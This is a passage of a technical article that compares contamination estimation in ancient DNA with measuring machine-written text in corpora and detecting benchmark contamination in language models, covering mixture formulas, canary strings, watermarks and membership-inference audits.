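Visokay and colleagues put detector results, instead of word counts, into the same kind of mixture model. Their clean reference group, 30 crawls from before 2022, proved essential. They had set the main detector to flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the old web pages in English only and 28.5 per cent of those in English and another language. An auditor who assumed that the detector flags 1 per cent of human text and 72.5 per cent of machine text would have calculated (0.285 − 0.01)/(0.725 − 0.01) and concluded that machines wrote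 38 per cent of the bilingual pages, all of which predate ChatGPT. A second, commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, so the main detector's flags were almost certainly errors. Many seem to come from the templates of particular websites.

The contaminated reference value is less secure. The detector caught 72.5 per cent of fully machine-written English text in collections unlike its training data. Including the collection it was trained on would have raised that figure to 89.9 per cent and led Visokay and colleagues to understate the share of AI text by about a fifth. They had to use a single figure for all other languages together, 36.3 per cent, measured on the output of models from around 2023. The estimate of 17.0 per cent for pages without English is therefore less certain than its published interval of 15.4 to 18.4 suggests.

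The Imperial College team's earlier estimate of up to 35 per cent was for newly archived English-language pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues count every page in a crawl, including old ones. The share in the whole web can keep rising after the share in new pages levels off, because new pages replace old ones that disappear. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the firm Graphite in which the share among new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Someone auditing a training corpus can't use either team's figure in place of measuring the corpus, since a developer who favours widely linked sites would probably start with much less machine text than one who takes whatever the crawler finds.

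### When people and machines change their vocabulary

The mathematics transfers from DNA to text unchanged. The reference groups are more of a problem, because a curator's DNA looks much the same in 2026 as it would have in 1990, whereas both human and machine writing have changed since 2022.

The word in the earlier example appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 6 per cent of machine sentences. If it now appears in 2 per cent of a corpus, the machine-written share, c, is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.06 − 0.01), or 20 per cent. But we can't tell from the 2 per cent figure whether people's own use of the word has changed. If they have picked it up from chatbots and now use it in 1.5 per cent of their sentences, c is 0.005/0.045, or about 11 per cent. If they instead avoid it for fear of sounding like a machine, and use it in 0.5 per cent, c is 0.015/0.055, or about 27 per cent.

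Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence of both habits and say it is unclear which is stronger. They expect either habit to have a smaller, slower effect than direct editing. That assumption was safe in 2023, but it gets weaker each year, and their projection for 2025 already extends three years past the last data. Researchers can't use archive dates to identify newer human text, because a date after 2022 doesn't rule out a chatbot, so they would have to watch people write. Visokay and colleagues used one collection of 95 recent essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI, but that is far too few to measure rare words in every field and country.

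Machine vocabulary probably changes faster. If newer models use the word in only 3 per cent of sentences, the same 2 per cent in the corpus means that c is 50 per cent. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use in scientific writing*, found a difference of nearly that size. They scored abstracts published between 2023 and September 2026, and the average machine share was 23.8 per cent with reference texts by GPT-3.5. With reference texts that Qwen2.5 wrote from the same human abstracts and instructions, it was 45.3 per cent. Similarly, Holzwarth and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used different reference texts and got 35 and 18 per cent for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

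By 2026, scientists had much newer models than Chen and colleagues' two, including GPT-6.1, which the team itself used to polish parts of the paper. In 2024, Liang and colleagues had found that reference texts by GPT-3.5 worked well for detecting text by GPT-4, but those were successive models from one company. Sharma and colleagues warn that using reference texts from OpenAI's models alone may miss text by Claude or Gemini.

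Errors in the contaminated reference value matter more as c rises, so this problem is growing. An auditor should therefore build several machine reference groups, including one from the models in common use when the corpus was written, and report the range of results. The excess-vocabulary method doesn't require choosing a model, but it depends more on the projection of human vocabulary. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than a narrow interval from either.

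### Edited text

Unlike a DNA read, a sentence can be written by a person and a model together. Suppose that in one corpus machines wrote 20 per cent of the sentences and people wrote the rest unaided. In another, people wrote every sentence and a model then lightly edited all of them, which raised the share of sentences containing the marker word from 1 to 2 per cent. The share in the first corpus is also 2 per cent, so the formula gives c = 20 per cent for both.

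Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on such cases. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When a model expanded a reviewer's outline into full prose, the estimator counted nearly all of the result as machine-written, although the points were the reviewer's own. Their c is therefore roughly the share of sentences worded by a model.

Other methods classify texts of mixed authorship differently. Visokay and colleagues ran their two detectors on texts that people had written with current models, with the model typically producing about three-quarters of the words. One detector flagged 94 per cent of these texts and the other 34 per cent.

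An auditor could add edited text to the mixture as a third source, with its own reference group and share. This works only if editing leaves a different pattern from a blend of human and machine writing. If editing moved every word's frequency a fifth of the way from the human value to the machine value, a wholly edited corpus would have the same word frequencies as one that was 20 per cent machine-written, and adding more words wouldn't help tell them apart. Real editing is probably less uniform, so the three sources may be separable in a large corpus, but the estimates will be less certain than with two.

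The more practical approach is usually to decide first what counts as contamination and then make the machine reference group to match. If an auditor wants to know how many reviewers had a model write their entire review, the reference reviews should be ones a model wrote from the papers alone. If heavy rewriting also counts, the model should rewrite human reviews.

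## Using known differences and planted markers

A DNA read can show its source almost by itself if it covers a diagnostic position, where the specimen and the contaminant differ. In text, a single word rarely shows whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence. Benchmarks have few natural differences that are this diagnostic, but their makers can plant markers before publication.

### Counting the contaminant's variant

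Geneticists find diagnostic positions for a Neanderthal by comparing known Neanderthal mitochondrial genomes with those of many living people and noting where the two groups always differ. If 400 reads from a bone cover such positions and 36 have the modern variant, the estimated contamination rate c is 36/400, or 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 12 per cent.

Damage can inflate the count where the specimen has a C and modern people have a T, because a decayed C looks like the modern variant. If 10 per cent of the specimen's Cs have decayed, the share of reads with a T is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.10, or 18 per cent, which is twice the true c of 9 per cent. A geneticist can leave such positions out, or set f₀ to 0.10 in the two-reference formula and get 9 per cent again.

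The nuclear genome has thousands of positions where most living people have a newer variant that no sequenced Neanderthal has. Peyrégne and Prüfer note that contamination estimates based on these positions tend to be too high, since the next Neanderthal sequenced may also have some of these variants.

For early modern humans, who have few diagnostic positions, the program contamMix compares whole mitochondrial genomes instead. Children inherit this genome intact from their mothers, so its variants stay together. contamMix treats the sample as a mixture of the specimen's genome and a panel of possible contaminants, and compares every read with all of them, allowing for sequencing errors. Its estimate of c is the share of reads it assigns to the panel.

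The user must first reconstruct the specimen's genome from the contaminated reads. Ziesemer, Ramos‐Madrigal and colleagues (2018), in *The efficacy of whole human genome capture on ancient dental calculus*, did this for old teeth and hardened plaque. They took the most common base at each position if at least three reads covered it and 70 per cent of them agreed. They then realigned the reads to the result, reconstructed the genome again, and ran contamMix with a panel of 311 human mitochondrial genomes.

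If contamination is heavy, the most common base at a position may be the contaminant's. Schmutzi, the package that includes contDeam, was built for this case. It starts from contDeam's damage-based estimate of c and uses damage and fragment length to infer which base at each position belongs to the specimen. It then compares the reconstructed genome with a database of possible contaminants to get a new estimate of c, and repeats both steps until the estimate stabilizes.

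Renaud and colleagues simulated a Neanderthal sample with 25 per cent contamination. A simple reconstruction from all the reads got 190 of about 16,565 bases wrong, while schmutzi got none wrong. At 50 per cent contamination, schmutzi got two wrong. On two real Neanderthal samples in which almost half the DNA was modern, schmutzi's estimates of c were closer to the count at diagnostic positions than contamMix's were. Both programs did well at around 1 per cent contamination. Neither can help if the contaminant has the same mitochondrial genome as the specimen.

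### One X chromosome, one variant

Two variants at the same position on a man's single X chromosome mean either a sequencing error or DNA from someone else. Geneticists distinguish errors from contamination by comparing positions where living people vary with neighbouring positions where they don't.

Suppose that 2 per cent of reads disagree with the majority at the variable positions, and 0.5 per cent at their neighbours. The extra 1.5 per cent comes from contamination. It understates c, because a contaminant often has the same variant as the specimen. If a typical contaminant differs from him at 30 per cent of the variable positions, then

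c = (0.020 − 0.005) / 0.30 = 5 per cent.

A geneticist can therefore detect contamination without knowing anything about the contaminant, but needs a rough estimate of the 30 per cent figure to work out the contaminant's share. If the true figure were 20 per cent, c would be 7.5 per cent.

The contaminant's sex also affects the estimate, because women have two X chromosomes and men have one. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cells behind a sample's DNA come from a male specimen and 5 per cent from a woman. For every 95 X chromosomes from him there are 10 from her, so c is 9.5 per cent on the X and 5 per cent on the chromosomes that both sexes have in pairs. Peyrégne and Prüfer therefore treat the X estimate as an upper limit for those chromosomes. The test also needs several reads at each position, which many old bones can't supply, and it doesn't work on female specimens. Geneticists can check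 female specimens for reads from a Y chromosome, but that finds only male contaminants.

### The order of a benchmark's questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use a symmetry in much the same way. A benchmark's file lists its questions in some order, often an arbitrary one. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, but a model that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. The basic test has three steps:

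1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and calculate it again, and repeat this m times.
3. Count the shuffles, k, that the model finds more probable than the published order. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

For a clean model, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5 per cent of the time. If none of 99 shuffles ranks above the published order, p is 0.01. With m shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a million requires at least 999,999 shuffles.

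Oren and colleagues therefore also built a faster version, which divides the questions into blocks. In each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero. Even a slight preference for the published order can give a very small p-value if it appears consistently across many blocks.

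Oren and colleagues tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they trained on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten sets of test questions added between 1 and 100 times each. The seven sets that appeared at least ten times all gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The three that appeared once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the method missed them. In another experiment, detection became fairly reliable at about four copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much, since Oren and colleagues cite evidence that one copy barely raises a model's score.

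Oren and colleagues also tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and two older public models on eight benchmarks. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With about 30 tests, chance alone would produce a result that small about 3 per cent of the time, and they rightly don't treat it as proof.

The test's guarantee against false positives holds only if the questions were published in an arbitrary order. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for at least one of two models that can't have seen them. One was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and the other had trained only on biomedical papers. Some files may group similar questions together, which would make the published order more predictable to any model. Benchmark makers can prevent this by shuffling the questions before publication.

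The test fails if the developer shuffles the questions before training on them, as Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) note in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*. It also needs the model's probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Tells* that the companies behind leading models reveal few or none, so outsiders can mostly run the test only on open models.

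### Clean-room tags and canary strings

Geneticists can also add a marker themselves. Liang and Nielsen (2011), in *Q&A*, describe how the team behind the 2010 draft of the Neanderthal genome did this after contamination had been a problem in earlier Neanderthal data. In the clean room, the team attached short artificial sequences to both ends of every DNA fragment. After sequencing, they kept only the reads with this tag, which excluded any DNA that got in after the fragments left the clean room.

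The tag can't exclude a curator's DNA that was already on the bone, because those fragments get tagged too, so the team still had to estimate c. They used mitochondrial differences, reads from the Y chromosome (all the bones were from females) and variation in the rest of the nuclear genome. Each method gave an estimate of 1 per cent or less.

A canary string is a unique random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. An auditor can give the model the start of the code and see whether it produces the rest. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce it by chance.

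Geneticists use the tag to identify material they want to keep, whereas developers use the canary to identify material they want to remove. The geneticist therefore loses one read when a fragment loses its tag, but a copy of the benchmark that loses its canary stays in the training data.

A model that reproduces a canary was trained on text containing it. That text was probably the benchmark, but it could have been a web page about benchmark canaries. A model that does not reproduce the canary may still have been trained on the questions many times. The canary may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it. Oren and colleagues cite work in which tests for memorised text began to succeed at 10 to 30 copies. The copies of the questions may also have lacked the canary, which is likely when people post individual questions on forums or put them in other datasets.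 If the developer removed every document containing the canary, only copies without it remain, and the model will not reproduce the canary whether or not it was trained on the questions.

When geneticists use mitochondrial DNA to estimate contamination, a low estimate doesn't show that the nuclear genome is clean. The nuclear genome can be far more contaminated, as it probably was in the three bones that Furtwängler and her colleagues studied. Similarly, a benchmark's questions can spread much further than the file that carries its canary, so finding no trace of the canary doesn't show that the training data is free of the questions.

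### Questions with planted answers

A marker inside the questions is harder to lose than one at the top of a file. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that contain an odd phrase, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition, and lists a randomly chosen option as the correct answer. A model that trains on these questions learns to choose that option whenever it sees the phrase.

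With one phrase and ten options, a clean model has a 10 per cent chance of favouring the planted option by luck, which is far too high for an accusation. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases, each with its own random option. If there are B phrases and K options, the chance that a clean model matches at least t of them is

Σ (B choose i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to B.

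With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model matches four or more phrases about 0.5 per cent of the time, and it matches seven or more less than once in a million. These rates hold however biased the model is towards option A, because the benchmark's makers chose the options at random.

Cheng and colleagues trained five open models for one pass on two multiple-choice benchmarks in which a tenth of the questions were planted. Each model matched at most one of the eight phrases before this training and at least seven after it. The same pass raised Llama 2's accuracy on one of the benchmarks from 16 to 48 per cent, so the test detected exposure that affected scores. These conditions made detection easy, though, because the models were tested just after training on the planted questions. A developer who noticed the repeated phrases could also delete those questions and train on the others.

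### Reworded questions

Benchmark makers can instead spread a faint marker over all the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each question, using a secret key to bias its choice of words. Before each token, the key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model becomes more likely to choose from it.

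To test a suspect model, the auditor feeds it the reworded questions and records its most likely next token at each point. About half of a clean model's predictions should be green. A model that trained on the questions has partly memorised them, so slightly more of its predictions are green. In one of Sander and colleagues' tests, 53 per cent of 47,000 predictions were green, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹. With 500 predictions, the same percentage would give a p-value of about 0.09.

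They trained models with one billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and replaced a few batches of ordinary text with reworded questions. The table shows the p-value for each benchmark, followed by the rise in accuracy in percentage points.

| Batches of benchmark text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
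| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test therefore gave the strongest evidence where the scores were most inflated, which is what an auditor needs. It missed the smallest of the three gains, which was three points on ARC-Challenge. The false-positive rate here comes from theory, because three results for a clean model are too few to measure it.

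Another approach, STAMP, makes several rewordings of each question, publishes one set and keeps the others private. If the published set is more predictable to a model than the private ones, the model has presumably trained on it. Huang and colleagues ran STAMP on models that had seen none of the versions. At a 5 per cent threshold, it wrongly flagged up to 15.8 per cent of trials on MMLU. STAMP uses one key for the whole published set, and some keys produce more predictable wording than others. The t-test then counts this single effect as a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

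Choosing the published version of each question by a separate random draw would be safer. With one published and four private versions, the published one should be the most predictable to a clean model for about 200 of 1,000 questions. A count as high as 260 would happen by chance about once in a million trials.

Huang and colleagues' own method needs only a model's output. They choose 250 random pairs of common words as a secret key and edit the questions so that the words in each pair occur together more often. For example, a question about what keeps the Moon in orbit gained the words "found" and "scientists". The auditor then asks the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and checks whether the words in the secret pairs occur together unusually often compared with all other possible pairs. If 5 per cent of all pairs pass a threshold, a clean model should have about 12 or 13 of the secret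 pairs above it, and would have 25 or more only about one time in a thousand.

Because the key is random, this false-positive rate holds for any model that never saw the edited questions. When Huang and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys on clean models, the rate generally stayed below the chosen threshold. They then trained four open models on three benchmarks with five keys each, and detected the watermark in 58 of 60 cases. TRACE, another watermark that needs only the model's text, succeeded in 36, and a version of the green-list test that uses only that text succeeded in 10.

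The test loses power as other text dilutes the benchmark. When the edited questions made up 3.3 per cent of the additional training text, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7 per cent, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger ones. Benchmark items would make up a far smaller share of a web crawl, and Huang and colleagues did not test their method on a model's main training run. Sander and colleagues did test theirs on main training runs, but they used small models and deliberately repeated the benchmark.

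Rewording can also change a question's correct answer. When a language model compared the original MMLU questions with the edited ones, it rated 96 per cent as still having the same correct answer. For the two watermarks that reword whole questions, the figures were 82 and 84 per cent, partly because a weaker model had done the rewording. Benchmark makers would need to check every question by hand. The watermark may also disappear if someone paraphrases the questions or translates them into another language and back, which Al-Lawati and colleagues point out preserves the meaning. Watermarking doesn't help with benchmarks that are already public.

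### From a yes-or-no answer to a share

| Method | What the auditor needs from the model | What a positive result shows | How an exposed model can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Its answers | It met a text containing the code | The copies it saw lacked the code |
| Order test | Token probabilities | It trained on questions in the published order | The developer shuffled them |
| Planted answers | Its answers | It trained on the planted questions | The developer deleted them |
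| Green-list watermark | Its most likely next tokens | It trained on the published wording | Someone paraphrased the questions |
| Secret word pairs | Text that it writes | It trained on the edited questions | Other text diluted them too much |

Diagnostic positions and the X chromosome give an estimate of c, while these text methods give a p-value for the whole benchmark, which is a poor guide to the contaminated share. After eight batches, Sander and colleagues' model had been trained on all of the three benchmarks and had gained about ten points on each, but the p-values ranged from 0.00003 to below 10⁻¹² because the benchmarks differ in size.

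Benchmark makers could come closer to estimating a share by dividing the questions into ten parts, each with its own key, and testing each part separately. But each test would have a tenth of the data. Testing the MMLU questions gave a p-value of 0.000002 after four batches, and testing a tenth of them would typically give about 0.07.

For multiple-choice questions that are already public, an auditor can adapt the order test to the answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so if the published order is arbitrary, a clean model should assign it the highest probability for about 4.2 per cent of the questions. If a model does so for 10 per cent, the same reasoning as for excess vocabulary gives a c of at least (0.10 − 0.042)/(1 − 0.042), or about 6 per cent. However, many benchmarks list numerical options from smallest to largest, and a clean model may well assign that order a higher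 probability. The 4.2 per cent would then be too low, and the auditor would have to measure f₀ on similar questions that can't have been in the model's training data.

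## Estimating how many benchmark items a model has seen

A developer who has the training data can count exposed items instead of estimating them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 items in a logic test (38.9 per cent) shared a run of 13 words or tokens with the training data, while the mathematics and commonsense tests had no overlap. The logic items came from the same pool as some of the training data, and nobody had checked them because the developers assumed the pool was for evaluation only. A count like this misses translations and thorough paraphrases, but it needs no reference groups.

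Outside auditors rarely have the training data. If a benchmark is already public and its makers planted no marker, an auditor can only examine how the model responds to each item. The auditor must then rely on membership scores, which are usually weak evidence about a single item but can give stronger evidence when combined across a whole benchmark.

### Four membership scores

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the training loss L divided by the number of tokens in the item. Training on an item lowers its average loss, so a low value suggests that the model has seen the item. But a plainly worded question also has a low loss, even if the model has never seen it.

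A compression-adjusted score divides the model's loss on an item by the item's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text has a low loss and also compresses well, so the division corrects for repetition. However, zlib finds only repeated strings. A sentence stating a famous fact doesn't compress especially well, yet a model can predict much of it without having seen that sentence.

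Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20 per cent. A new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and a memorised text should contain fewer. Suppose two items have ten tokens each. In the first, the model gives eight tokens a probability of 0.9, one 0.2 and one 0.01. In the second, it gives every token a probability of 0.5. The average loss is about 0.7 for both items, but over the two least probable tokens it is 3.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Min-K% therefore suggests that the model has seen the second item, but that item might instead simply contain no unusual words.

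The fourth method compares a model's loss on an item with its loss on neighbouring texts, which are copies with a few words changed. If the loss is much lower on the original, the model may have memorised the exact wording. But changing words usually makes a sentence slightly less natural, so the original tends to have a lower loss even in a model that never saw it.

### What a score shows about one item

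*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested these and other scores on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It matched the exposed and unexposed texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, so that a score couldn't succeed by detecting differences in style. The AUROC, averaged over four model sizes, was 0.65 for the average loss, 0.68 for the compression-adjusted loss, 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.59 for neighbouring texts. None of the other 11 scores that work without labelled examples exceeded 0.68, nor did three methods that learn from such examples.

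An AUROC of 0.68 is of little use for judging one item. If the scores of clean and exposed items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the clean items catches only about 16 per cent of the exposed ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 items where c is 10 per cent, that threshold would flag about 16 exposed items and 45 clean ones.

GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, is an important exception. On its questions, the five best scores averaged an AUROC of 0.97 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.99 for its successor, OLMo 3, which is high enough for an auditor to classify most items individually. OLMo 2 was trained on each GSM8K question about six times and each sampled web page about nine times, yet the web pages were much harder to detect, so repetition doesn't explain the result. Mathematical content doesn't explain it either, because posts from a mathematics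 forum were also hard to detect. Purpose-written problems are apparently easier to detect than text from the web, but the reason is unclear.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a score's accuracy on a general test holds for a particular benchmark and model. The auditor has to estimate that accuracy from control items that resemble the benchmark.

### Adding up weak scores

Shihab and colleagues built their audit, published in August 2026, around such controls. The auditor needs clean control items, which the model has not seen, and seen control items, which it has. The audit has four steps:

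1. On one part of the controls, choose a membership score and note whether exposure raises or lowers it.
2. On a second part, calculate the score's efficacy, e. This is the gap between the average scores of the seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among the clean items.
3. Score the benchmark and a fresh set of clean controls, and find the difference between their averages.
4. Pool the two sets, deal the scores at random into groups of the original sizes, and find the difference again. Do this 199 times, then calculate the p-value as in the order test, with the random deals in place of the shuffles.

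Keeping the parts separate matters because a score chosen for its performance on certain items will look better on those items than on others.

Like the two-reference formula, the audit treats the benchmark as a mixture of clean and contaminated items. If a share c of the items is contaminated, the average shifts by c times the gap between the two groups. Chance also moves the average, typically by the standard deviation divided by √m, where m is the number of items. The shift from contamination is therefore c·e·√m times as large as the typical chance movement, where e is the gap divided by the standard deviation.

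For a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the average has to be 1.645 chance movements above the clean value before the auditor reports contamination. For a power of 80 per cent, meaning that the test detects the contamination four times out of five, the expected shift must be 0.84 larger still. Adding the two gives the smallest share that the audit can reliably detect:

c ≈ 2.49 / (e·√m).

With an e of 0.5, 1,000 items are enough to detect a c of about 16 per cent. Detecting 5 per cent takes about 9,900 items, because halving the detectable share requires four times as many items. The table gives other values, and its second column shows the AUROC that corresponds to each e if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores don't always follow such curves, and two scores with the same AUROC can have different efficacies.

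| e | AUROC | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | not detectable | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

An auditor can use the rule to interpret a negative result. If an audit of 1,000 items with an e of 0.5 finds no contamination, it would probably have detected a contaminated share of 16 per cent or more, but could easily have missed a share of 5 per cent. The wheat reads from Bouldnor Cliff raised the same difficulty, since a test on 150 reads would often misclassify modern DNA as old.

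These figures assume that the auditor knows the average clean score exactly. If the auditor estimates it from n clean controls, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n). With the 250 clean controls that Shihab and colleagues typically used and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share in a 1,000-item benchmark rises from 16 to 35 per cent. Even with unlimited benchmark items, it would fall only to 31 per cent, so an auditor with few clean controls should collect more of them before scoring more of the benchmark.

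Better statistics would help an auditor less than a better score would. Shihab and colleagues show that, for small shares, the best possible test of the same responses follows the same rule with e replaced by ρ. The square of ρ is the average of (r − 1)² over clean items, where r is the ratio used in the mixture likelihood, an item's probability if contaminated divided by its probability if clean. For two bell curves of equal width with an e of 0.5, ρ is 0.53, so using the full likelihood instead of the average score would lower the smallest detectable share only from 16 to 15 per cent.

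### When the formula gives too few items

Shihab and colleagues tested the rule in 12 settings, which paired each of six small models with two collections of text, Wikipedia and news. In each setting they trained the model on four copies of each text in a random half of a set of 1,400, and kept the other half as clean controls. The data passed their validity checks, which included a check for mismatched controls, in nine settings. They then built audit sets in which the model had seen 20 per cent of the texts, and measured how often the test detected this.

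The efficacies were between 1.7 and 3.5, far higher than for a typical membership score, because the models had just been trained on the texts. The formula therefore gave small audit sizes, from 14 to 72 items. None of the nine audits reached the target of detecting contamination 80 per cent of the time. Eight detected it between 61 and 74 per cent of the time, and the ninth only 1 per cent. In those eight settings, the formula typically gave about 60 per cent of the items that the test needed.

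A badly measured efficacy, e, is probably not the main cause, because efficacy was fairly stable across sets of items in an earlier round of this experiment. The bell-curve approximation is a more likely cause, since it is poor for a few dozen items. The permutation test's false-positive rate was also below its nominal 5 per cent, which lowers power. Shihab and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

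They fixed the planning by simulating the test. Their program draws scores from the calibration items, 20 per cent seen and 80 per cent clean, runs the permutation test on them, and repeats this many times for each possible audit size. It picks the smallest size that reaches 80 per cent power with a safety margin, then checks that size on a second set of calibration items and increases it if necessary.

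In eight of the nine settings, the simulation gave audits of 30 to 120 items, with power between 78.5 and 92 per cent. Six reached the target, and the other two missed it by an amount that chance could explain. The typical audit, however, was about a third larger than necessary.

In the remaining setting, the simulated power never reached the target, so the program gave no audit size. The formula's 22-item audit had detected contamination 1 per cent of the time in this setting. The score chosen there, the comparison with neighbouring texts, had separated the two groups in the calibration items but did not separate them in the audit items. Min-K% was the best score in five of the nine settings, compression-adjusted loss in three and neighbouring texts in one, which is a good reason to choose the score afresh for each model.

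The formula may be more reliable for the larger audits that weak scores require. In a separate experiment with efficacies between 0.65 and 0.86, it gave 371, 208 and 301 items for three training runs. Shihab and colleagues tested only sizes that doubled at each step, and power first reached 80 per cent at 512, 256 and 512 items, so the true requirements could be close to the formula's figures. An auditor can use the formula for a first estimate, but should simulate the actual test before relying on a negative result.

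### Exact, paraphrased, shuffled and answer-only exposure

An efficacy measured on exact copies may not apply to a benchmark that leaked in another form. Shihab and colleagues examined this by adding items from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, to the training data of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. They continued the model's training for 400 steps on ordinary text that included four copies of each chosen item. The items took one of four forms:

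- the exact question and answer;
- a paraphrase that kept the answer, accepted only if two automatic judges agreed that the meaning was the same;
- the text with its words in shuffled order;
- the answer without the question.

They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run. Each contaminated run had a matching clean run, with the same background text and number of steps but no added items. For each run, they measured the gap in average loss between the chosen SQuAD items and others they had held out. They then subtracted the clean run's gap from the contaminated run's and divided the result by the spread of scores in the clean model.

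The last column of the table treats each contrast as an efficacy and applies the formula, which is only a rough guide.

| Form of exposure | Contrast with the clean run | Smallest share detectable with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 8% |
| Paraphrased | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 11% |
| Shuffled | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 18% |
| Answer only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | none |

The order was the same for all five seeds, but this isn't a strict comparison of the four forms. Only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the judges, so the model saw fewer paraphrased items than exact ones.

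In this experiment, paraphrases had about 70 per cent as much effect on membership scores as exact copies did. This is encouraging, since paraphrases defeat several other methods. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the test based on the published order of the questions misses paraphrases and items that leak one at a time. Membership scores may do much worse with translations, given that Min-K%++ failed on the models that Abbas and his colleagues had trained on Arabic versions of the items.

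Answer-only exposure left no detectable trace, at least with 200 items and four copies of each. Shihab and colleagues would have reported a small effect of 0.19 without the clean runs, which showed the same gap in models that had not been trained on the answers. An auditor who can't retrain the model has no such comparison and could mistake the gap for exposure. An audit based on this score could also miss a leaked answer key.

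The experiment used one small model, one benchmark and recent, concentrated exposure, so its results are weak evidence of how detectable four copies would be after a full training run on trillions of tokens.

### A guaranteed lower limit on c

The permutation test answers only whether c is above zero. Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower limit on c that is valid at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. The controls still have to match the benchmark. The method starts from the two-reference formula, (f − f₀)/(f₁ − f₀), and allows for the largest plausible sampling error in each average. For scores between 0 and 1, the allowance for a group of n items is

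√(ln(6/0.05) / 2n), or about √(2.4/n).

To find the lower limit, the method subtracts the allowances for the benchmark and the clean controls from the numerator, and adds those for the seen and clean controls to the denominator. If the result is negative, the lower limit is zero.

With 512 benchmark items and 250 clean controls, the allowances on the top line total 0.17, so the benchmark's average must exceed the clean average by more than that. But in six settings that Shihab and colleagues measured, the average scores of seen and clean items differed by only 0.11 to 0.26. At those differences, exposing 20 per cent of a benchmark would raise its average by only 0.02 to 0.05.

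The lower limit stayed at zero in all their experiments. They calculate that certifying a c of 10 to 20 per cent would require between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group, depending on the share and the score. Although a limit above zero would be trustworthy, a limit of zero is not evidence that the benchmark is clean.

An ordinary estimate from the two-reference formula needs fewer items because it relies on stronger assumptions about the errors. With an e of 0.5, 1,000 benchmark items and 1,000 clean controls, its 95 per cent interval would extend roughly 18 percentage points either side of the estimate, even if the average for seen items were known exactly. An estimate of 20 per cent would then have an interval of roughly 2 to 38 per cent. Shihab and colleagues leave open whether methods with stronger assumptions can give a useful interval at realistic benchmark sizes. AuthentiCT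 is one such method for DNA.

### Reads and test items

Damage at one end of a read is about as informative as a good membership score for one text, so the main advantage of DNA is the number of units. In the illustrative bone from earlier, 30 per cent of ancient reads and 1 per cent of modern reads have damage at an end. The gap is 0.29 and the standard deviation among ancient reads is 0.46, so e is 0.63. The best score in the OLMo 2 test had an AUROC of 0.68, which corresponds to an e of about 0.66.

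With 1,000 reads, a geneticist could detect contamination of about 12 per cent in this bone, which is no better than the benchmark auditor's result. With 10,000 reads, about the number AuthentiCT needs, the figure is 4 per cent, and with a million it is 0.4 per cent. Geneticists can often sequence more of the same extract if the first result is too imprecise.

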